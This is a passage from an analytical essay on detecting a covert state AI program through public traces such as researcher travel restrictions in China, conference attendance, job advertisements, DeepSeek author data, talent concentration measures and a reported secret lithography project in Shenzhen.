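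The observer would have to wait about 18 months before taking the silence seriously, to allow a year for papers already under review and six months for an embargo like the one reported at DeepMind. Meanwhile, the observer could check whether the eight had turned up on company patents, in lists of contributors to new models or at a start-up. A start-up can hide for a while, but it usually has to attract investors and customers, so a commercial explanation should become less likely as the silence continues. Even then, the evidence would suggest restricted work of some kind, not necessarily a weapon or an attempt to build AGI.

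None of these methods would detect a program inside a company that already publishes little, because the staff's publication records would barely change.

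## Travel limits, missed conferences and researchers who disappear from view

Researchers at a company that publishes little may still give talks, sit on panels and visit colleagues abroad, so an observer can look for people who have stopped traveling as well as people who have stopped publishing. This has become harder in China, where officials and companies have restricted foreign travel by a growing number of leading AI researchers since early 2025. A missed conference is now often the result of those restrictions rather than secret work.

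### How China's restrictions grew

Most of what outsiders know about the restrictions comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. Only two of the measures below appear in published rules.

| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Officials advise AI executives and researchers against travel to the United States | Unnamed sources |
| March 2025 | Some DeepSeek staff reportedly lose their passports or their freedom to travel | Unnamed sources |
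| March 2026 | Officials bar two founders of the start-up Manus from leaving China | Unnamed sources |
| May 2026 | Leading AI researchers at private companies reportedly need approval to go abroad | Unnamed sources |
| July 1, 2026 | New rules limit sending technical staff abroad in connection with prohibited exports | Published rule |
| September 15, 2026 | Ministries gain an explicit power to stop people who break technology-control rules from leaving | Published rule |
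| Late September 2026 | Some researchers' and executives' families reportedly need approval too | Unnamed sources |

Chinese officials discouraged executives in AI and robotics from visiting the United States or its allies unless they had to, according to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), a Reuters summary of the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* describes these as warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, not an official ban. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already declined an invitation to a February 2025 AI summit in Paris, and the founder of another large start-up had canceled an American trip in 2024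 on instructions from Beijing.

The Manus case concerned Meta's $2 billion purchase of the company, which makes AI agents. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that China's economic planning agency summoned co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, who live in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (2026) reports that they could still travel within China. In April the government demanded that Meta undo the purchase.

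Two months after the Manus meeting, Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies had begun requiring approval for foreign trips by people in advanced AI work whom they considered strategically important, at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, points out that Beijing has held the passports of academics and state-company executives for years. Restricting travel by employees of private AI companies was new, and it was unclear whether seniority or job determined who needed approval.

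On September 28 Bloomberg reported that the requirement had spread to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), the Taiwanese site Newtalk's account of the report, stresses that this was not a blanket ban and that outsiders did not know whether it applied to every restricted person's family. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) adds, from the same report, that agencies had already informed several specialists, according to two sources, and that Beijing planned to lengthen the list over time.

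### When the DeepSeek restrictions began

Published accounts disagree by a year about when travel controls on DeepSeek's staff began. In May 2026, The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* said the controls began "earlier this year" and were first publicly reported in March. It also placed that report shortly after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model and at about the time of the Wall Street Journal story on American travel. R1 came out in January 2025, and Timsina's summary of the Journal story carries the date 2 March 2025, so the first report must be from March 2025 and "earlier this year" is an error.

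The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* supports the earlier date, since it also describes the measures as a response to the sensation R1 caused that January.

Bloomberg's statement that private-sector restrictions began in early 2026 can still be correct, because it seems to describe a different measure. In the original DeepSeek story, the technology news site The Information cited three people familiar with the company and reported that executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely. Bloomberg's sources described government agencies requiring staff at several companies to get official approval for travel. An employee could have handed a passport to DeepSeek in 2025 and needed a government agency's permission a year later.

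It is uncertain who ordered the first measure. The Asia Business Daily attributes it to the Chinese government in one sentence and to High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, in another. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says it was unclear who gave the order and how many people it affected. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time, so even a complete ban would have covered a small group.

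### What the published rules allow

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its exit and entry regulation on July 31, 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) described it as a way to standardize border administration and protect travelers' rights and national security. When it took effect, Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) described it as barring citizens whom the state considers a potential threat to technology security.

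Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), in Sinocism's translation, lets ministries stop a citizen from leaving if the person "violates export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the law firm Han Kun, conclude that an exit ban requires a violation, and that a person's occupation or employer is not enough. They also find that the regulation creates no new general system of exit approval.

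CISTEC, a Japanese organization that advises companies on trade controls, expects broader use. Its *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) reads Article 4 as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of a specific export law, and cites the Manus case as an earlier example of such a ban. Song and Guan's reading fits the wording better, but "other regulations" could be interpreted broadly. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said outsiders would learn how China applies the rules only from actual cases.

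Those cases may be hard to find. Article 6 requires the authorities to give a person written reasons for an exit ban, but lets them withhold notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A researcher might therefore not learn of a ban until they reach the airport. Article 4 sets no maximum length for bans over technology rules, whereas bans for endangering national security while abroad last from six months to three years.

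The regulation therefore doesn't explain the approval requirement that Bloomberg described in May. That requirement predates the regulation, applies to people not accused of any violation, and extends to their relatives. It presumably comes from unpublished instructions or pressure on employers. Someone who read only Chinese law would underestimate how many researchers need permission to travel.

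### Valuable people and secret projects

The reported motives all concern losing people, knowledge or companies. Officials feared that researchers would reveal confidential information abroad, that American companies would acquire Chinese technology, and that the United States would have executives detained as bargaining chips, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request.

The measures that accompanied the travel limits fit these motives. When DeepSeek restricted its staff, Zhejiang province began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. In April 2026, according to The Next Web, government agencies told Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital in new funding rounds without clearance. The outbound investment rules that took effect in July restrict sending technical staff abroad, training people across borders and giving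 remote technical guidance when these relate to prohibited exports. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* interprets the whole pattern as China treating scientists and engineers as strategic assets.

A government might restrict its best AI researchers' travel whether or not some of them worked on a secret project. DeepSeek was giving away its model weights when its staff reportedly had their passports taken away, and the Manus founders had sold their company to an American one. The restrictions are good evidence that Beijing values these people but weak evidence of a covert program, even though such a program would need the same controls.

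The more people the travel controls cover, the less they reveal about whether a particular researcher works in a covert program. The Next Web suggests that the affected group could grow to several thousand researchers. Suppose a covert program exists and employs 200 of the 3,000 researchers who need permission to travel. The chance that a given researcher in that group works in the program is 200 in 3,000, or about 7 percent. If only 250 people needed permission, including the same 200, the chance would be 80 percent.

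A travel approval rule that covers many researchers also makes a missed conference weaker evidence of secret work. Suppose that a member of a covert program would miss a given foreign conference 90 percent of the time, and that other leading Chinese researchers used to miss it 30 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 3, so an absence would raise an observer's estimate that a researcher belonged to the program from 5 percent to about 14 percent. If the approval rule causes the other researchers to miss the conference 75 percent of the time, the ratio drops to 1.2 and an absence raises the estimate only to 6 percent. Attendance also becomes weaker evidence that a researcher is outside the program. It would have lowered the estimate to 0.7 percent before the rule, but lowers it only to about 2 percent afterward.

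Selective restrictions would be more revealing, particularly if they applied to an odd mix of people. A government worried about poaching would start with founders and famous researchers, as China seems to have done. Suppose those researchers traveled freely, but a specialist in training large models, an expert on underwater sound, a designer of rugged power supplies and a cryptographer, all with different employers, stopped going abroad in the same spring. A shared project would be a better explanation than commercial secrecy, because no single company would lose much if a rival hired all four. The mix of skills might also suggest the project's purpose.

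An outsider would struggle to notice such a group, however. Nobody publishes the list of people who need permission, and the four names would mean nothing to someone who didn't know they were connected. The four people might also have an innocent connection, such as a joint research contract that involved export-controlled equipment.

The family rule adds little to the case for a secret program, because a state has reason to restrict the families of anyone it fears losing. People are less likely to stay abroad if their spouses and children are at home. The rule could also change which researchers outside observers are able to track. Bloomberg's report, as relayed by InternetUA, suggests that ambitious Chinese specialists may now choose early in their careers between staying and emigrating. If many leave before they are well known, young names will disappear from Chinese institutions and reappear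 at foreign ones. That movement also has other causes. The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States had already fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

### How to measure who attends

To identify researchers who have stopped traveling, an observer needs a record of who used to travel, and no single public source provides one. Lists of accepted papers are the easiest to collect, but they don't show which authors attended the conference. If a paper has eight authors, only one may need to go, often the student who did most of the work. A senior researcher can be listed on ten papers at a conference without attending.

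Registration lists are better evidence, although organizers rarely publish them. Attendees can sometimes see other participants in the conference's mobile app, and organizers may release totals by country. These totals can show a general decline but not whether a particular specialist stayed away. Some people register but do not attend, so even a complete list overstates attendance.

Changes to the list of speakers are the most precise trace, because they show both the original plan and the departure from it. An observer can save the conference program when it first appears and compare it with later versions. A speaker may disappear from the list, send a junior colleague or switch to a video talk. If several speakers from one institute withdraw in the same week, they probably received a common instruction. This method covers only people prominent enough to be invited, who are also the people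 Beijing reportedly restricted first.

Chance absences are common. If an ordinary researcher skips any given conference 40 percent of the time, the chance of missing three in a row is 0.4³, or 6.4 percent. At that rate, about 35 of the 544 contributors named for the three Chinese models discussed earlier would miss three in a row without any travel restriction. The true number would be higher, because a new baby or a canceled travel budget can keep someone at home for a whole year.

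Attendance also depends on where a conference is held. The International Conference on Learning Representations met in Singapore in 2025 and in Rio de Janeiro in 2026. A doctoral student in Shanghai could fly to Singapore in about five hours, but getting to Rio required more than a day of travel and a far more expensive ticket. A fall in Chinese attendance between those two years would therefore be unremarkable.

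Difficulty getting visas also keeps people away from conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, added a second site in Mexico City to its 2025 meeting in San Diego, and its organizers cited trouble getting travel visas as one reason. An observer who counted only the people in San Diego would have recorded some of those in Mexico City as missing.

### The sanctions dispute at NeurIPS

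In March 2026 a dispute arose over a NeurIPS rule that could have removed many Chinese researchers from the conference's program at once. WIRED reported that the conference's new handbook barred institutions under American sanctions from services such as peer review and publication. The handbook linked to a government search tool that covered far more organizations than the conference had to exclude, including large Chinese technology companies.

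Chinese researchers protested, and some called for a boycott. The China Association for Science and Technology, a state-backed body, said it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would not count papers at the 2026 conference when assessing researchers for funding. The organizers soon reversed the policy, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, and limited the exclusion to those on a much shorter sanctions list.

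A Chinese name could disappear from the conference because the researcher feared rejection under the first version of the rule, joined the boycott, or decided that a paper without official credit was not worth the trouble. Some authors may also have chosen another conference before the reversal. These causes are unrelated to a covert program, but all of them would affect many institutions in the same few weeks, and such a simultaneous change would otherwise look suspicious.

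A comparison with another conference would help. If the same authors attended a meeting in Asia a few months later, the dispute probably explains their absence from NeurIPS. If most of them attended but one group of specialists did not, the observer could focus on why that group stayed away, which is a narrower and more interesting question. Approval requirements also complicate this test, since officials who discourage trips to the United States and its allies might allow one to Singapore.

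### Dead and missing scientists in the United States

In the spring of 2026, a list of about ten dead or missing Americans attracted wide attention in the United States. Most had some connection to nuclear, space or defense research. In April the FBI said it was looking for links among the cases. Some commentators suspected a foreign campaign against American scientists, and others suspected a secret project that the victims had known about.

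At least one of the deaths had a known, unrelated cause. Nuno Loureiro, who directed the fusion laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was fatally shot at his home in December 2025. Prosecutors identified the killer as a man who had studied in the same university program in Portugal as Loureiro and had also carried out a mass shooting at Brown University. William Neil McCasland, a retired general who once commanded the Air Force's research laboratory, disappeared from Albuquerque in February 2026, more than a decade after he left the service. The list also included an administrative employee of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and an astronomer.

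The list started from deaths and disappearances, not from a fixed group of people, and a connection with "nuclear, space or defense research" is easy to find. If 100,000 current and former employees would have qualified and one in 500 of them died each year, there would be 200 deaths a year, or 600 in three years, from which anyone could pick ten that seemed strange. Ten strange cases would suggest something unusual only if violent deaths and disappearances were more common in the whole group than among similar people in other jobs.

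The cases fit recruitment into a covert program even less well. A government that hires a scientist for secret work wants to avoid questions, so it provides a cover story, a mailing address and a plausible employer rather than leaving the family to call the police. When physicists moved to Los Alamos in 1943, many brought their wives and children, and relatives elsewhere could write to a post office box in Santa Fe. A missing-person report is therefore evidence against recruitment, although it may point to a crime, an accident or an illness.

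### Engineers removed from a Chinese academy's list

The South China Morning Post reported that in 2026 the Chinese Academy of Engineering removed several prominent defense specialists from the list of members on its website without explanation. They included a nuclear weapons scientist, a radar engineer and a missile designer. Coincidence is unlikely here, because one institution removed all the names and must have done so deliberately. The main remaining explanations are a purge and new secrecy.

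A purge explains more of the facts. Since 2023 the Chinese leadership has removed two defense ministers, several missile commanders and a number of defense industry executives, many of them in corruption cases. Officials often lose their public titles months before the authorities announce an investigation, if they announce one at all. The engineers had run large organizations and controlled large budgets, which made them likely targets.

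Secrecy is a poor explanation for the deletions. The engineers' names, photographs and specialties had been public for years, and foreign analysts already had copies. Deleting them in 2026 protected almost nothing and drew attention to the fields that anyone running a secret program would want outsiders to ignore. A state hiding a new project would also have more reason to conceal its younger working scientists than the best-known members of an academy. An observer could test the secrecy explanation by checking whether the engineers kept their other posts. A purged official usually loses all of them, whereas someone on secret work might keep an honorary title or a seat on a harmless committee.

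China has successfully hidden scientists before, and those cases looked quite different. Deng Jiaxian, a physicist who had returned from the United States in 1950, was 34 and not yet famous when he told his wife in 1958 that he was changing jobs and could not say where he was going. He stopped publishing, worked on China's first atomic and hydrogen bombs, and remained almost unknown to the public until 1986, a few weeks before he died. No academy deleted his name and no newspaper reported him missing. Foreign observers could have noticed his absence only if they were already tracking him.

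## Recruitment drives and the concentration of talent

The Chinese state approached Deng Jiaxian privately. The organizers of a program that needs hundreds of people may not know them all by name, so they have to advertise, pay recruiters or work through a public talent program.

### What a job advertisement reveals

An employer that wants suitable applicants has to tell them something true about the job. Most advertisements name the employer, the place of work and the skills required, and some mention a security clearance or the number of vacancies. Chinascope's *Chinese Military Cyber Attack Unit Recruits Computer Science Students* describes a May 2004 notice on the website of Zhejiang University's computer science college. The notice invited master's students to join Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), in the Pudong district of Shanghai.

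Nine years later Mandiant, an American security company, identified Unit 61398 as the source of cyberattacks on the United States. According to Help Net Security's *More (circumstantial) findings reinforce Mandiant's APT1 claims*, Mandiant used the notice to support its account of whom the unit hired and where the unit worked. A reader in 2004 could have learned from the notice that the unit existed, where it was and that it wanted computer scientists, but not that it would break into foreign networks.

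AI companies' advertisements are more detailed. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, examined vacancies at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. One ByteDance job required knowledge of software made for Nvidia chips, while another favored applicants who knew the Chinese Ascend and Cambricon chips. DeepSeek was hiring for a data center in Inner Mongolia, so outsiders knew where to look for it. But Wu and colleagues could not tell how many chips any company had.

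In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) studied job postings from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI had 15 vacancies related to a consumer device. It wanted people to build a camera system for a portable, battery-powered product and to run AI models on the device itself, so Denain and Hutcheson could describe the product fairly well.

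Job vacancies do not show how many people a company already employs in a field. A company with 20 vacancies may be expanding a large team or starting a new one, and a single advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. Wu and colleagues add that a company with no vacancies in a field may already have a team there.

### Counting advertisements over time

One job advertisement seldom means much, so analysts collect many and count them at regular intervals. They have to save each one promptly because employers take them down. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of vacancies at Anthropic and OpenAI. Analysts then remove duplicates, identify the employers, sort the jobs by skill and location, and compare the totals with earlier ones.

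Sorting job postings causes many of the errors. CSET's *U.S. Demand for Talent at the Intersection of AI and Cybersecurity* searched for cybersecurity skills and found many unrelated jobs, most of which it could remove by excluding five career areas. It also cautions that employers list skills they don't require. A search for "AI" also finds unrelated jobs, such as those for people who only use or sell AI, so CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* sets out a method for identifying the technical jobs that involve developing it.

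Percentages can also mislead. In March 2026, research made up 7 percent of OpenAI's vacancies. The company's 21 chip-design vacancies made up 3 percent, which implies about 700 vacancies in all and roughly 50 in research. Advertising another 700 sales jobs would have halved the research share without changing the number of research vacancies.

The baseline level of AI hiring also changes quickly. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, the share of the site's postings that mention AI peaked in early 2022, fell, began rising again after ChatGPT appeared, and reached 4.2 percent at the end of 2025. Growth in China has been far steeper. China Daily's *Spring recruitment season highlights surging demand for talent in AI roles* (2026) reports that AI-related postings on the recruitment platform Maimai were about twelve times as numerous in the first two months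 of 2026 as a year earlier. If a Chinese institute had quadrupled its AI vacancies over that year, they would still have grown more slowly than the market.

### Military hiring in the open

*Assessing China's AI Workforce* (Peterson, Luong and Feldgoise, 2023) found very few Chinese job advertisements from the military. The study started with 6.8 million advertisements from four major job boards, collected between April and July 2021. About 955,000 were for technical occupations, and 58,229 of those contained an AI keyword. The team searched these for the PLA and for 13 universities with defense ties that were under American export restrictions, and found 81 advertisements, or 0.14 percent. Nine of the universities placed 79 of them, and the PLA placed two.

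Both PLA jobs were at a research institute in Nanjing that develops drones and military training simulators. One was for an engineer to write software that detects and tracks objects in video. The other was for a designer of aircraft structures, who would probably not count as an AI specialist. Several of the university jobs also involved drones, including work on navigation, flight control and image recognition.

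More surprisingly, only six of the 79 advertisements came from a main campus. Beihang University, an aerospace university in Beijing, placed 30 advertisements, all for branch institutes in Kunming, Nanchang, Ningbo and Hangzhou, so an observer who watched only the Beijing campus would have missed them.

Peterson and colleagues think the PLA recruits most of its AI specialists elsewhere, for instance at university job fairs, on defense job boards and through internal channels. Their data cover only one spring, so they cannot show whether military hiring was rising. The data also come from before ChatGPT's release, when even civilian employers had little reason to advertise for people to train large language models.

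Other military recruitment in China is quite open. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *The Technical Backbone* analyzes the PLA's 2025 plan for recruiting non-commissioned officers with technical training from civilian institutions.

The PLA can also buy AI instead of hiring people to build it. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied the PLA's AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. According to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*, they found 2,857 award notices and 1,560 suppliers, of which 338 won more than one award. With that many suppliers, the PLA needs fewer AI engineers of its own, so counting its vacancies understates how much AI it uses.

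In the United States, Denain and Hutcheson found that OpenAI and Anthropic each had ten vacancies for jobs selling to government. One of OpenAI's and two of Anthropic's concerned national security. Makridis and Alterovitz compared public and private employers' AI vacancies by demand, pay and requirements. An observer would need this sort of baseline before calling a government agency's hiring unusual. A clearance requirement is weak evidence by itself, because around four million people in the country hold clearances.

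One would expect a large military adopting a useful technology to do all this hiring and buying, with or without a secret program to build frontier models. The likelihood ratio of this evidence for such a program is therefore close to 1.

Hiring for frontier development would involve different skills, such as training one model across thousands of chips, keeping those chips running together and preparing large amounts of text. If a military institute with no commercial products advertised for several such specialists at once, that would be more informative than a hundred vacancies for drone engineers. The same advertisements would be less informative if they came from a company not known for AI, at least in China, where Wu and colleagues note that even Meituan, best known for food delivery, has built a 560-billion-parameter language model.

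A search that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the AI vacancies in Peterson and colleagues' sample would produce about 580 false leads, seven times the number of defense advertisements in the sample.

### Advertisements that exposed front companies

CyberScoop's *Latest 'Intrusion Truth' data dump peels back layers on Chinese front companies* describes how, in January 2020, an anonymous group called Intrusion Truth used job advertisements to find suspected front companies for Chinese state hackers. Five technology companies in Hainan, an island province in southern China, were using the same wording to advertise for people who could break into computer networks. Some of them had almost no other presence online. Intrusion Truth searched for the phone numbers and addresses in the advertisements and found eight more companies that seemed to be linked to the first five. Six of the 13 shared one phone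 number.

The group acknowledged that the skills alone would have proved little, because ordinary companies hire people to attack their own systems to find weaknesses. The repeated wording and shared phone number were harder to explain innocently. One of the companies, Hainan Xiandun, had also advertised for female English translators, preferably Communist Party members, an odd requirement for a computer security firm.

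American prosecutors later supported the group's conclusion about Hainan Xiandun. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* announced an indictment, unsealed in July 2021, alleging that provincial state security officers set up the company to hide the government's role in hacking. The indictment also alleges that staff at a university in Hainan helped run the company's payroll and provided a mailing address. No court has tested these allegations.

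The case is encouraging for anyone trying to find a covert employer, but nobody knows who is behind Intrusion Truth, and the group may have learned about the companies some other way before looking for public evidence. If so, the advertisements could confirm a suspicion but might not have been enough to raise one.

### State talent programs

China also recruits experts abroad through talent programs, in which national or local authorities help employers attract them, often with money or housing. Officials have sometimes publicized these efforts widely. Strider's *PRC Talent Recruitment Goes Virtual* (2021) describes how a Party-supervised office in Shanghai launched a series of online events for experts and graduates overseas in March 2020 and supported employers who wanted to hold video interviews.

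The best-known national program, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008. Chinese officials largely stopped mentioning it in 2018, after American investigators took an interest in its members. Scientists who dropped their Thousand Talents titles that year were more likely trying to avoid trouble with American universities and the FBI than hiding secret work, though an observer might have suspected otherwise.

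A researcher's return to China through such a program is weak evidence of a covert project because many returnees take ordinary university or company jobs. An offer far above the usual rate would be stronger evidence.

### DeepSeek's authors before and after its fame

Some of the newest data on AI researchers who return to China come from studies of DeepSeek's staff. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, examined the 223 people named on the company's first five papers. They found profiles for 211 in OpenAlex, a public catalog of research, and identified past or present employers and universities for 201. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, where Zegart works, published an update covering two more papers.

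| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever affiliated with an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors of every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

As far as the catalog shows, more than half of the authors had never studied or worked outside China. Of the 49 with an American affiliation in the 2025 study, 31 had it for only a year. In the update, 70.3 percent of the authors who had moved between countries had ended up in China.

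That last figure is not a general rate of return, because everyone in the sample had worked on a Chinese company's papers and most of them would therefore be in China. A list of OpenAI's authors would make it look as though most Chinese researchers stay in the United States. To measure the rate, a study would have to start with Chinese students at American universities and follow all of them.

Some of the career histories also look wrong. The 2025 study places DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer center and a nonprofit for infants and toddlers. It has DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, but by the usual accounts he studied and worked in China. It credits another author, Minghua Zhang, with more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York, which has long employed an atmospheric scientist of that name. The catalog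 has probably merged different people with the same name. Such errors would inflate the number of authors with American experience and their citations, so the share who never left China may be higher than 55 percent.

The modest reputations of DeepSeek's authors before the company became famous matter most to an observer looking for a hidden team. Zegart and Johnston stress that the team was more experienced than news reports had suggested, and its median of 249 citations was not far below the 338 for authors credited on OpenAI's o1 model. But a watch list limited to researchers with 500 or more citations would have missed over half of DeepSeek's authors, including about half of the 31 who wrote every paper. The median for those 31 was 501, though the update gives the earlier figure as roughly 700 and does not explain the difference. By 2026 the authors were much easier to find, partly because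 other researchers had cited their DeepSeek papers so often.

A watch list of experienced researchers has a similar weakness at other Chinese companies. Wu and colleagues found that the six they studied asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at leading American laboratories. Excluding vacancies that state no number raises the Chinese average to 3.4. Nearly a fifth of the Chinese companies' engineering jobs were for students and recent graduates, many of whom would have no publication record to track.

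DeepSeek's author lists also show how a change in crediting can look like growth. The first paper, in January 2024, had 86 authors, and the second, in May, had 156. But the second list included business staff and data labelers, whom the company had left out of the first. Only about 107 of the 156 worked on research and engineering. If all of the original 86 did too, the technical team grew by about a quarter, while the author list grew by 81 percent.

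Thirty-one people were on all five early papers, and the update also found 31 on all seven. These should be the same people, unless the update's stricter rules for inclusion changed the count. This is evidence that the state had not moved DeepSeek's leading researchers to secret work elsewhere, but it is mild because DeepSeek has credited people who had already left, and some researchers did leave. Ground News (2026) summarizes a CNBC report that Liang, after losing key researchers, required prospective investors to promise not to poach his staff.

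### How to measure concentration

If a covert program collects specialists from many places, talent should become more concentrated. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which they devised to judge how far a few companies dominate a market. The observer finds each institution's share of the researchers, squares it and adds up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where s₁ is the first institution's share, s₂ the second's, and so on up to n institutions. Suppose five institutions employ 100 leading researchers. If each has 20, the index is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. If one has 60 and the others have 10 each, it is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40.

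The index is also the chance that two researchers drawn at random from the list work at the same institution, if the same person can be drawn twice. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized institutions that would produce the same concentration. In this example, that number falls from 5 to 2.5.

A merger raises the index without anyone moving. If two of the five equal institutions merge, the shares become 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent, and the index rises from 0.20 to 0.28. An expensive hiring campaign also raises the index, and AI companies have run several. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026) lists 33 publicly reported moves among five leading American AI laboratories between January 2025 and August 2026, including a wave from OpenAI to Meta in mid-2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100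 million.

A year later, Fortune (2026) reported that two of Google DeepMind's best-known researchers had announced their departures within 48 hours and that others had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the two, Noam Shazeer, who co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, left for OpenAI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs* (2026) reported that Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of his team from the start-up Character.AI. An observer who saw such moves without the employers' names might well mistake them for a government assembling a team.

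A covert program could leave the index unchanged. If it took eight researchers from each of the five equal institutions and hid where they worked, the observer would see 12 left at each, and the index would still be 0.20. Counting the missing 40 as a sixth institution would raise it only to 0.23, and the observer would not know whether they really worked in one place. The index is therefore better at detecting a team gathering at a known site, such as an institute that has publicly hired 30 specialists, than one gathering at a secret site.

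### The secret lithography project in Shenzhen

Observers can learn from recruitment even when a state hides where the recruits work, as a recent case shows. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) described a secret government project to build a machine for making advanced computer chips. The project was not itself developing AI, although AI needs such chips. The account relies largely on unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters.

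The machine uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to etch circuits thousands of times thinner than a human hair. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' sources said a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate the light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

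The recruits included Chinese-born engineers and scientists who had recently retired from ASML. One veteran received a generous signing bonus and, to his surprise, an identity card in a false name. Inside the compound he recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases, and managers told him to call them by those names. Nobody outside was to know what they were building or that they were there. About 100 recent graduates worked on copying parts from ASML machines. A camera filmed each desk, and the graduates earned bonuses for reassembling a component.

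Huawei, the electronics company, coordinated a network of companies and state institutes that involved thousands of engineers across China. Some of its semiconductor staff slept at work during the week, and those on sensitive tasks had limited access to their phones. Huawei kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing.

Some traces of this effort were available before Reuters published its account:

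| Trace | Who could have seen it |
|---|---|
| Signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) for chip experts abroad, in a drive that began in 2019 | Readers of government policy documents |
| Eight patent filings in 18 months on EUV light sources, from a Shanghai team led by ASML's former head of light source technology, Lin Nan | Readers of patent filings |
| "Uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers at an optics institute in Changchun, in a March recruitment call | Visitors to its website |
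| Sales of older ASML equipment, as late as October 2025 | Users of an auction site |
| Approaches to ASML employees by Huawei recruiters since at least 2020 | The employees, and anyone they told |
| The Shenzhen site, the finished prototype, the false names and the 2028 target | Insiders |

An observer could have concluded from the public traces that China was working hard on EUV light sources and optics and was paying well for people who understood them. That was useful but not very surprising, since the government had openly made self-sufficiency in chips a priority. Nothing in the list pointed to Shenzhen or to a complete machine. The Changchun institute's recruitment call also came late, around when the prototype started working or shortly afterward.

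Even experts in the technology could not tell how far China had got. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop it, but according to Reuters the prototype was already running. He may still prove right about a machine that can mass-produce chips, because the optics remained a serious problem. The recruitment record could not have shown how far China had got.

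An observer might have done better by starting from ASML and following its former EUV specialists. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) reports one China watcher's view that the project was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. Yet European privacy laws limit how far ASML can track people who leave. The project had also chosen recruits whose absence would attract little notice, since retired engineers are expected to leave professional life and new graduates have no careers to interrupt.

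The false names would not have fooled an observer who was following the real people. They were meant to hide the recruits from other workers at the site, but the ASML veterans still recognized one another. Someone familiar with the engineer's recruitment told Reuters that he had recognized his old colleagues.

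## How few people a hidden program would need

Thousands of engineers across China contributed to the lithography effort, and people who knew about the Shenzhen prototype eventually described it to Reuters. A covert AI program might need far fewer people. An observer's chance of noticing it depends on how many researchers it recruits, how many of them were publicly known, and how far they have to move. A rough formula combines these:

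visible disappearances = recruits × share on the observer's list × share of those who visibly move or go quiet

Suppose a program recruits 200 researchers, 60 percent of them are on the list, and 80 percent of those move to another city or stop publishing. The observer can expect 96 disappearances. In the earlier example of 5,000 researchers who average four papers a year, about 92 publish nothing by chance, give or take ten, so the program would roughly double the total. If both shares are only 20 percent, the same 200 recruits produce eight disappearances, too few to notice. A program of 40 with the original shares would produce 19, so it would be easier to detect than the program of 200 with the lower shares.

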